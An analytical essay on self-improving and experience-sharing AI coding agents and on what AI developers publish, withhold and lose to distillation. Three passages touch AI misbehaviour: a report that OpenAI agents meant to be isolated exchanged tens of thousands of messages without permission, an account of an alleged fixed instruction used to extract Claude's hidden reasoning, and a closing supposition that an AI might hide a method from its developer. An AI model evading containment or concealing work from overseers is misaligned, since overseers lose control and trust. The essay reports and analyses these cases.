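The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. For most changes nobody can produce such a proof, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proofs with tests. They began with one agent that had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view or overwrite whole files. The weights of its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed. Only the surrounding code did, including the tools, the instructions and the order of the steps. Each round of the process works as follows:

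1. A program chooses a parent from an archive of all earlier agents that still work.
2. Another model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

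1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so a weak agent that nobody has built on still has a good chance.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from Python projects. The original agent solved 20%. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part of the method changed.

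| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent does all the rewriting | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is evidence that self-improvement compounds, because agents made more progress when improved agents did the rewriting. The archive mattered even more. Only about half of the new agents could still edit code, and without an archive a poor rewrite became the starting point for everything that followed. The best agent's lineage twice dropped below a parent's score before recovering. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the differences in the table are probably not due to chance.

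Other models could use the improved code, but the benefit varied. It raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23.0% to 33.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini. The best agent from the Polyglot run, which had used o3-mini, gained only about one point on Polyglot with either of two Claude models. A procedure that suits one model may therefore do little for another that can run the same code.

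The archive's branches never exchange experience. If one branch invents a better file editor and another learns to choose the best of several attempts, no agent has both improvements until a single branch discovers both, as happens in clonal interference among bacteria. Later work has changed how such systems choose parents. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of whole clades, where a clade is an agent and its descendants.

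### Agents that learn from one another

In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) kept the archive and let agents learn from other branches. They argued that AI agents can exchange tools and records directly, so they needn't evolve along lines of descent as organisms do. In each round, two parent agents produce two new ones.

To choose parents, the system records which tasks each agent has solved. If one agent solves a tasks, another solves b, and both solve c of the same ones, the distance between them is

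1 − c/√(ab).

For example, two agents that each solve 30 tasks, 24 of them the same, are 0.2 apart. An agent's novelty is its average distance from the four agents most similar to it. The system then ranks the archive by

score = α × √novelty

and takes the top two. An agent that solves 60% of its tasks and has a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.24. One that solves 50% and has a novelty of 0.25 scores 0.25 and ranks higher. Performance still counts for more, because an agent with half the success rate needs four times the novelty to draw level.

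The two parents then share what they have learned:

1. Each contributes the changes made to its code so far, its attempt at a randomly chosen task it failed, the full log of that attempt, and the test results.
2. The system puts all of this into one pool.
3. For each parent, a model reads the whole pool and suggests changes to that parent's tools, instructions or way of working.
4. Each parent rewrites its own code accordingly, so the two can use the same experience differently.
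5. The new agents take the tests, and those that still work join the archive.

Weng and colleagues compared this with a system modeled on the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which each agent saw only its own records, though of the same kinds. On SWE-bench Verified, the groups ran for 30 rounds and the isolated agents for 60, so each method produced 60 agents. The table includes a separate repair test, described below.

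| Measure | Isolated agents | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent, SWE-bench Verified | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Worst of the top five, SWE-bench Verified | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Best agent, Polyglot | 68.3% | 88.3% |
| Useful tools in the best agent, out of nine | 5 | 8 |
| Earlier agents that contributed to the best one | 9 | 17 |
| Average rounds needed to repair a planted fault | 5.0 | 1.4 |

Sharing added little expense. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $13,000 with either method, and nearly all of that went to testing agents. In terms of the import test, sending was almost free, translating was easy because the agents shared an ancestor and ran on the same models, and the system would have tested each new agent anyway.

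### Where the gain came from

The agents' tools show most clearly how sharing helped. Weng and colleagues identified nine additions to these tools that had driven the improvements. The best isolated agent lacked four of them, although other branches had already found all four. The best agent from the groups had eight, five of which came from different parents. The isolated agents therefore had more trouble combining tools than inventing them.

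The number of contributing ancestors is weaker evidence, because each round in a group draws on two parents instead of one. The count would rise faster even if the new agents learned nothing from the extra parent.

To test repair, the researchers put a fault into an agent's code and counted the rounds until it was fixed. In five trials, the groups needed one or two rounds and the isolated agents four to six. But each group paired the faulty agent with a working agent from the same parent group, which gave the faulty agent access to records of how a healthy relative worked. The test is a good illustration of how much faster importing a solution can be than rediscovering it. It is weaker evidence of robustness, because a system with an archive could also discard the faulty agent and go back to a healthy one.

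The improvements mostly concerned tools and working methods, so they also worked with other models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The final agent roughly matched the best openly available human-built agent, which scored 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and far exceeded one that scored 52.0% on Polyglot. But those agents ran on GPT-5, so these comparisons can't separate the quality of the code from that of the model.

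### How much of the gain was due to sharing

Groups and isolated agents both started with Claude Haiku 4.5 and switched to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 after the same share of their runs. The switch may explain part of the rise from the starting scores, but it can't explain the gap between the methods.

The difference in results might come from how the methods chose parents. The group system always took the two top-ranked agents and rewarded novelty, while the Darwin Gödel Machine chose at random, with a preference for agents with few children. Zhang and colleagues had found that changing how parents are chosen could lower scores on SWE-bench by ten points. Weng and colleagues don't report a test of groups chosen in the same way but without a common pool, which would be needed to isolate the effect of sharing.

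They also report no repeat runs. Gaps of 14 and 20 points would be far too large to be luck if their runs varied as little as the three earlier runs on Polyglot, but those earlier runs used older models. All the groups had two members, so the experiment can't show whether larger groups would do better or would overload each agent with other agents' records.

The two SWE-bench scores don't seem to come from the same set of tasks. A score of 56.7% is possible with 60 tasks (34 correct) but not with 500, while 71.0% is possible with 500 (355 correct) but not with 60. The isolated agent's score therefore probably comes from a small sample, which gives it a standard error of about six points. The Polyglot scores match 53 and 41 correct out of 60, and chance in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the difference.

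SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) rates the benchmark "Flawed". These faults make it hard to judge how good an agent that scores 71% is. They matter less for comparing the two methods, because both used the same benchmark and the gap between them was wider on Polyglot.

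### Four agents with shared notes

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison closer to the one missing from the group experiment. Its agents look for better solutions to a single problem, such as making a program run faster, rather than rewriting their own code. They keep a shared folder of scored attempts, notes and reusable procedures. Each agent works separately and decides what to read from the folder and what to add.

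On the hardest programming problem, the starting program took 147,734 processor cycles and the previous best solution took 1,363. One agent running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 1,350 cycles, and four agents with a shared folder reached 1,103. The four made 596 attempts, compared with 56 for the single agent, so the extra attempts could explain some of the difference. But four agents that shared also beat the best of four separate runs on all three problems where the two were compared.

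The agents often built on one another's programs. On the hardest problem, 36% of attempts started from another agent's work. These attempts set a new best score 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts, and produced two-thirds of the new records. But the agents chose what to build on, so they may have picked the most promising programs, which would have been good starting points whoever wrote them.

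A single agent also benefited from its own notes. When Qu and colleagues stopped it from writing notes and procedures, its result worsened by 251 cycles, from 1,350 to 1,601. Adding three partners improved the result by almost as much, 247 cycles. An agent with a long task has to pass knowledge to its later self, and doing that better may help as much as learning from other agents.

Notes helped less on easier problems, where they were often lists of settings the agent had tried. On harder problems, agents recorded why a change had worked or which approaches had always failed. These findings took longer to rediscover, so they were more useful to share.

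### Skills pooled across users

Agents that work for different people may repeatedly solve the same problems. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent this by collecting records of each user's sessions and turning them into shared skills, which are written procedures that an agent can load when needed. The records include every action and error message, because a wrong file path or badly formatted command may not show in the agent's final answer.

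At night, a model compares sessions in which a skill succeeded with sessions in which the same skill failed. It can then revise the skill, write a new one or make no change. The system tests each proposed change against the current version and gives it to all users only if it performs better.

The researchers tested this for six days with eight simulated users, whose agents all ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The table gives success rates for the four kinds of task they reported. It separates increases that followed the adoption of a new or revised skill from those while the skills stayed the same.

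| Task | Day 1 | Day 6 | Rise after a change in skills | Rise with the same skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.01% | 60.34% | 6.33 | 0 |
| Search | 22.73% | 34.55% | 7.27 | 4.55 |
| Creative work | 11.57% | 21.80% | 10.23 | 0 |
| Safety | 24.00% | 32.00% | 0 | 8.00 |

The last column raises doubts about the results. The nightly log lists no new skill before the later increase in search or the only increase in safety. According to the log, the system had retested its existing skills and got a higher score, so those increases may just be chance. The reported scores could also hardly fall, because the system always carried its best result forward.

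The remaining gains are also hard to attribute to sharing, because Ma and colleagues compared later days with the first day, not with eight users who each improved their own skills. One of the most useful new skills was checking that a file exists before reading it, which a single user's agent could have learned alone.

SkillClaw gives better evidence about the burden of checking. Across the four kinds of task, the system proposed changes 19 times and adopted them only six times. Some of the rejected changes may have been harmless, but the system had to test them all. Skills also helped more with some problems than others. In a smaller test, success at saving a report correctly rose from 28% to 100% after one round, while success at working out deadlines rose only from 41% to 48%. Working out a deadline takes judgment that is harder to write down than the one fact an agent needs when it doesn't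 know where to save a file.

Other systems have moved experience between different models. *EpiCon* (2026) reports that a bank of shared experience raised average scores on 11 benchmarks by 3.2 points when the receiver used a different model from the contributor, and by 4.2 points when it used different surrounding code. When a second system added its own experience to the bank, the benefit to the first depended on the task and on which system had contributed. In *Evolving-RL* (2026), a model trained to extract skills from experience produced skills that helped a second model more than the skills the second model had extracted itself. A system can therefore benefit more from another system's skills than from its own if the other system is better at extracting them.

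Skills learned in one kind of work can lower an agent's performance in another. *GDPevo* (2026) moved skills between three areas of business. When agents had written the skills from worked examples, moving them lowered performance in five of six cases. In the worst case, skills learned in finance lowered an agent's score by 5.0 points on tasks in business-management software. Skills that agents had written after reflecting on feedback did better. Half of those transfers raised scores, by up to 6.5 points, and the worst lowered them by only 1.0 point. A system that shares everything it learns may therefore pass on skills that suit only its own work.

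### When everyone has the same ideas

Sharing can also make agents more alike, which leaves them less to learn from each other. The three best agents in the group experiment all contained the same three code changes, which together had added 42 points to their scores. This similarity is good if those changes are the right ones. But if all the agents pursue one promising idea and it stops producing improvements, the group no longer has a different approach to try.

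Qu and colleagues measured how varied their agents' strategies were by comparing keywords in the titles of the agents' attempts. On the hardest problem, 43% of the keywords used by either of two agents were used by both. If the two agents' lists are equally long, each agent shares 60% of its keywords with the other, though the researchers concluded that more than half of each agent's keywords were unique. They give no figure for agents that worked separately, so we can't tell from the overlap whether sharing made the agents more alike.

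Groups of language models that discuss ideas may be especially prone to this problem. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that such groups lose variety when they generate open-ended ideas, and *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes a similar narrowing.

Copies of one model can converge without communicating. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about AI agents that do safety research, reports that separate runs settled on the same strategies and made the same kinds of mistakes. In the experiment on weak supervisors described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the company gave each of its nine Claude agents a slightly different starting point, such as a set of tools to try, to keep them from pursuing nearly identical ideas.

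This gives a self-improving system a reason to work with models other than its own copies. A different model may be the better partner even if it takes more effort to understand.

Agreement among copies is also weak evidence that a finding is correct. *OpenKAGE* (2026) describes a shared store of knowledge that records when several agents have confirmed a claim. Before correcting one of two conflicting claims, the store checks whether each holds under different conditions, such as by day and by night. This is a sensible way to keep errors from spreading, but copies with the same blind spot could all confirm the same mistake. Running a test would catch more of these errors than asking another copy.

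### Agents with no secrets to keep

The experiments on these systems all measure how much sharing helps, but not whether an agent would choose to share. No agent's owner stood to lose an exclusive advantage by sharing. In the group experiment, agents competed to become parents, so an agent could in principle lose its place by helping a partner. But a program collected every agent's records, so no agent could withhold anything.

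Qu and colleagues gave their agents more choice, but they described the other agents as colleagues and told each agent to contribute what it found. The researchers also added regular reminders because agents might otherwise forget to use the shared folder. An experiment to test agents' motives for sharing would have to let them decide what to reveal and give them something to lose by revealing it.

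Agents sometimes share information without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages and files on a large scale. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) put the number of messages at more than 70,000. The agents all belonged to one company, so they were not sharing with rivals.

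## What AI developers publish, withhold and lose to copying

AI companies, unlike the coding agents, have findings worth keeping from rivals and can refuse to share them. A company and its models together are also the closest existing thing to a self-improving system.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

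Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

Anthropic based these self-reported figures on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The figures also don't measure how much faster the research goes.

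METR's November assessment measured the speed of Anthropic's progress using the company's own index of test scores. The Indian Express reports that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this number is very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

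Staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, those with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's productivity differs from a company's. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar doubts about a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports.

But the staff could be right about their own tasks even if the company is only twice as fast. If half of the research work goes 12 times as fast and the other half doesn't speed up (invented figures), the whole goes 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this problem in programming at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck once Claude was producing most of the code.

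A company's figures about itself can also be too low. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public August risk report understated how much the company's AI development was accelerating.

### What developers keep

Developers guard most closely whatever would save a rival the most work. Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the weights of their leading models, so customers send questions to the companies' servers and get text back. The companies also try to protect the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, because a rival can learn more from that reasoning than from the answer.

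Developers also keep whole models to themselves for a time. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration included three that finished training recently, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. All three were still unreleased when METR published its assessment in early November. Anthropic's researchers therefore had better tools than any customer or competitor could buy, like the staff of Hanson's imaginary UberTool. The parallel is partial because Anthropic sells its other models and may hold new ones back for safety testing as well as for advantage.

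AI developers once disclosed much more about their training methods. In 2017, Google researchers published the design of the transformer, which OpenAI used to build its GPT models. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, its training data and the computing used, citing both competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. This delay fits von Hippel's idea that companies publish know-how after it has lost most of its value as a secret.

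Anthropic withheld details of its progress as well as its methods in the METR assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that the redactions covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Even without technical instructions, that analysis could help a competitor by showing which problems Anthropic had found worth working on.

Developers can't keep a model's answers secret because they sell them, so they use contracts to restrict what customers do with them. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* explains that OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models. OpenAI can't easily tell whether a customer is training a rival model on its outputs, because any such training happens on someone else's computers.

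### The Cursor contract

Cursor is a code editor that gives programmers access to models from several companies. OpenAI had supplied it with models for nearly four years when SpaceX bought it in August 2026 for $60 billion. SpaceX had become a direct competitor of OpenAI in February by absorbing xAI, the maker of the Grok models. SpaceX had also been training a model jointly with Cursor, according to Fortune (2026).

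On August 28, two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI announced that it would end the contract on November 12 and give Cursor no new models in the meantime. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it was not confident SpaceX would obey its terms. It also wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI.

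OpenAI also had a commercial motive to cut off a rival's product. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. The planned cutoff would not have fully prevented copying, because programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by paying OpenAI directly, and the answers would still have appeared in SpaceX's product.

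When the deadline arrived, OpenAI extended Cursor's access to its models instead of cutting it off, and on December 2 the companies announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that the editor, now called Grok Build, has the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI says that the agreement gives stronger protection against misuse of its models and their outputs, and that technical work by both companies made it possible.

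Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* says OpenAI hasn't explained its change of mind or described the new protections. It repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI may want more revenue before going public and that SpaceX may want OpenAI as a data center customer.

Under the test for giving knowledge out, OpenAI compares what SpaceX's customers pay with the exclusive value it might lose if SpaceX learned from the answers. With a contract that SpaceX obeyed, OpenAI would keep the payments and lose very little. The reversal suggests that rivals can trade even after one accuses the other of cheating, if they find terms that make cheating harder. But OpenAI is selling the use of its models, and nothing in the announcement suggests it will teach SpaceX how to build them.

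### What developers give out

Many companies release open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, made possible most of the experiments on exchanging internal states. Researchers at large companies also still publish some of their methods, including Google's methods for training across distant data centers.

Developers also share protocols. In 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. A protocol is worth little to a developer that keeps it private, because it becomes useful only when others adopt it. Hanson's expectation that developers would converge on common standards has held up well in this case, even among companies that hide their training methods from one another.

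Rivals also sell each other computing power. Clubic repeats a report that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centers. That helps a competitor train better models, but SpaceX reveals nothing about Grok.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Anyone can study or build on the mathematics, but only OpenAI can use the model.

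### Why results come out before methods

A competitor can do more with a training method than with a theorem. Suppose that a method lets its holder produce ten valuable results a year. A rival that gets one of those results has only that result, but a rival that gets the method can produce ten a year of its own, and some of them may be better training methods. The value of keeping the method exclusive therefore includes the value of much of what it later leads to, while a proof about geometry probably does little to speed up AI research.

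Results can also advertise a model without revealing how it works. In Arrow's account, a buyer can't judge information without acquiring it. Publishing a proof written by the model partly avoids this problem, because mathematicians can check the proof and infer that the model is good while learning almost nothing about how to train one. Publishing the training method would also impress people, but the company would give up what it hoped to sell.

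Anyone who proves a theorem has a reason to publish quickly, because credit normally goes to whoever publishes a proof first. If OpenAI had kept a theorem secret for a year, someone else might have found it, and OpenAI would have gained nothing from the delay. A training method, however, earns money for the company that has it while nobody else knows about it.

This explanation works less well for companies that give away weights. They hand over a means of producing results, although they often keep the training data and methods private. A company behind the leaders has less to lose by sharing weights, because its strongest competitors already have better models. It may also gain users, reputation and improvements made by outsiders. If its models later took the lead, it would have more reason to withhold the weights. Willingness to share may therefore depend more on a developer's competitive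 position than on a general commitment to openness.

### Copying through customer accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

By October, Anthropic had named seven Chinese companies and alleged much larger campaigns. The table gives Anthropic's figures for four of them, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The daily averages assume that each campaign ran for the whole period.

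| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | June and July | 56,000 |

Anthropic says that Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude reveal its reasoning before it answered, then trained Alibaba's Qwen models on that reasoning. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent almost three million requests a day.

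Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded requests from their own users to Claude, and Moonshot allegedly showed its users the replies as if its Kimi model had written them. This would have given the companies a cheaper source of realistic prompts, as well as good answers.

The alleged campaigns would have cost little for the amount of training data they yielded. If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 2,000 tokens at $25 per million (both invented figures), the whole collection would contain about 300 billion tokens and cost $7.5 million. Training a model with 30 billion weights on all of it would take about 5.4 × 10²² calculations, slightly fewer than the INTELLECT-1 volunteers used in 2024. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would contain only about 14 million tokens if they average 20,000 each, so publishing them would give rivals very little to train on.

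Anthropic alleges that Alibaba, in addition to copying Claude, used it to build training infrastructure and to help with research on model design. When a company sells a model that is good at AI research, competitors can use it for their own research, and no defense against distillation would prevent that.

Anthropic has since added software that detects attempts to extract reasoning. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports the company's claim that its defenses cut distillation by 90 to 99%. The defenses also block a small number of legitimate requests, and some developers had to update their software. Anthropic says it turned away significant revenue from distillers, who were paying for trillions of tokens. If so, it judged that it would lose more by answering them than it would earn, although it also cites the danger of spreading its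 models' abilities without their safeguards.

### How strong the accusations are

OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models on September 30, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). It said a campaign to extract hidden reasoning had involved more than 15,000 users since July, and it linked a core group of them to Moonshot. US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation in a September 8 advisory, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

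Two developers and the US government thus broadly agree, and the developers can see who uses their systems. But the developers have a commercial interest in restricting their competitors, and they haven't published the account records that would let outsiders check the attributions. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much any model learned from them. IBTimes UK describes a later report that Moonshot and DeepSeek relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train new models, but the report is based on anonymous sources and no public technical evidence confirms it.

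Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, covered Anthropic's earlier accusation against Alibaba. Alibaba had not answered the reporters' request for comment when it was published. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and said that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well.

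Tian is right that distillation is common, as Anthropic also says. Companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. His point bears on whether copying without permission is wrong, but not on whether Alibaba did it. The clearest admission of broken terms comes from an American company, xAI. According to OpenAI, Musk made the statement under oath.

### Staff moves and independent rediscovery

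Employees also take knowledge with them when they leave. California, where many AI companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In 2025, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new AI group. They couldn't legally take code or weights, but they still knew which experiments had failed. A new employer may learn more from one such person than from any number of a model's answers, which show what the model can do but very little about how it was trained.

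Some apparent leaks are independent discoveries. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning and published few details of the training. In January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot each published a paper describing how they had used reinforcement learning to train their own models to reason in this way. They could hardly have copied o1's hidden reasoning unless they had found a way around OpenAI's protections.

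OpenAI's announcement may still have helped them, because it confirmed that the approach worked and every competitor then knew where to look. Even when a developer reports a result without its method, rivals can rediscover the method sooner because they no longer spend time on the alternatives. Suppose ten approaches look equally promising and each takes a month to test. A team that tests them one at a time needs five and a half months on average to find the right one, while a team that already knows which one works needs only one month.

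### What a four-month lag can show

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models lagged closed models by four months. Developers of open models could stay that close without any leaks, so the lag doesn't show that secrets leak within four months.

If the computing used for leading models grows fivefold a year, a developer with equally good methods and 58% of the leader's computing reaches each level of capability four months later, even if the two never communicate. Many of those methods are in published papers, and others may be easy to rediscover.

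On the same assumptions, a developer with a tenth as much computing would be about 17 months behind. If it were only four months behind, something else would have to explain the smaller gap. That might be distillation, but it could also be more efficient training or a focus on the tests used in the comparison. Identifying the cause would require knowing how much computing each company used and what data it trained on, and companies keep both secret.

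A different measure shows the gap growing. Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. This counts against the idea that copying quickly erases any lead, though it doesn't prove that distillation is ineffective, since the gap might have grown more without it.

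Both measures also compare only released models. One of the Anthropic models that METR examined had been unreleased for at least three months, so an open model four months behind the public leader may have been seven or more months behind Anthropic's best internal model. Infobae reports that Anthropic had estimated its own acceleration at 1.7 times, a figure that changed when METR included unreleased models.

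If distillation had been closing much of the gap, open models trained since Anthropic introduced its new defenses should fall further behind. But the result would be hard to interpret if the distillers have moved to OpenAI's models, as IBTimes UK's sources claim.

### Choices that people made

People made all these decisions under pressures that an AI system might not face. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its staff decided what METR could publish. Trade-secret law protects companies that keep their methods private, and competition law makes some agreements between rivals risky. Researchers want credit for their work, so they have a reason to publish even when an employer would prefer silence.

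An AI system with its own aims might not want money or credit, and would then have less reason to sell its answers or publish its proofs. It might share a training method with a competitor's model if both wanted the same outcome, or hide one from its own developer. Contracts like the one between OpenAI and SpaceX would also be harder to enforce against an AI system than against a company, because courts have no established way to penalize a model.

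Developers sell answers that competitors can learn from because the income pays for the chips used to train the next model. A self-improving system that had to buy its own computing would still face some pressure to do the same.
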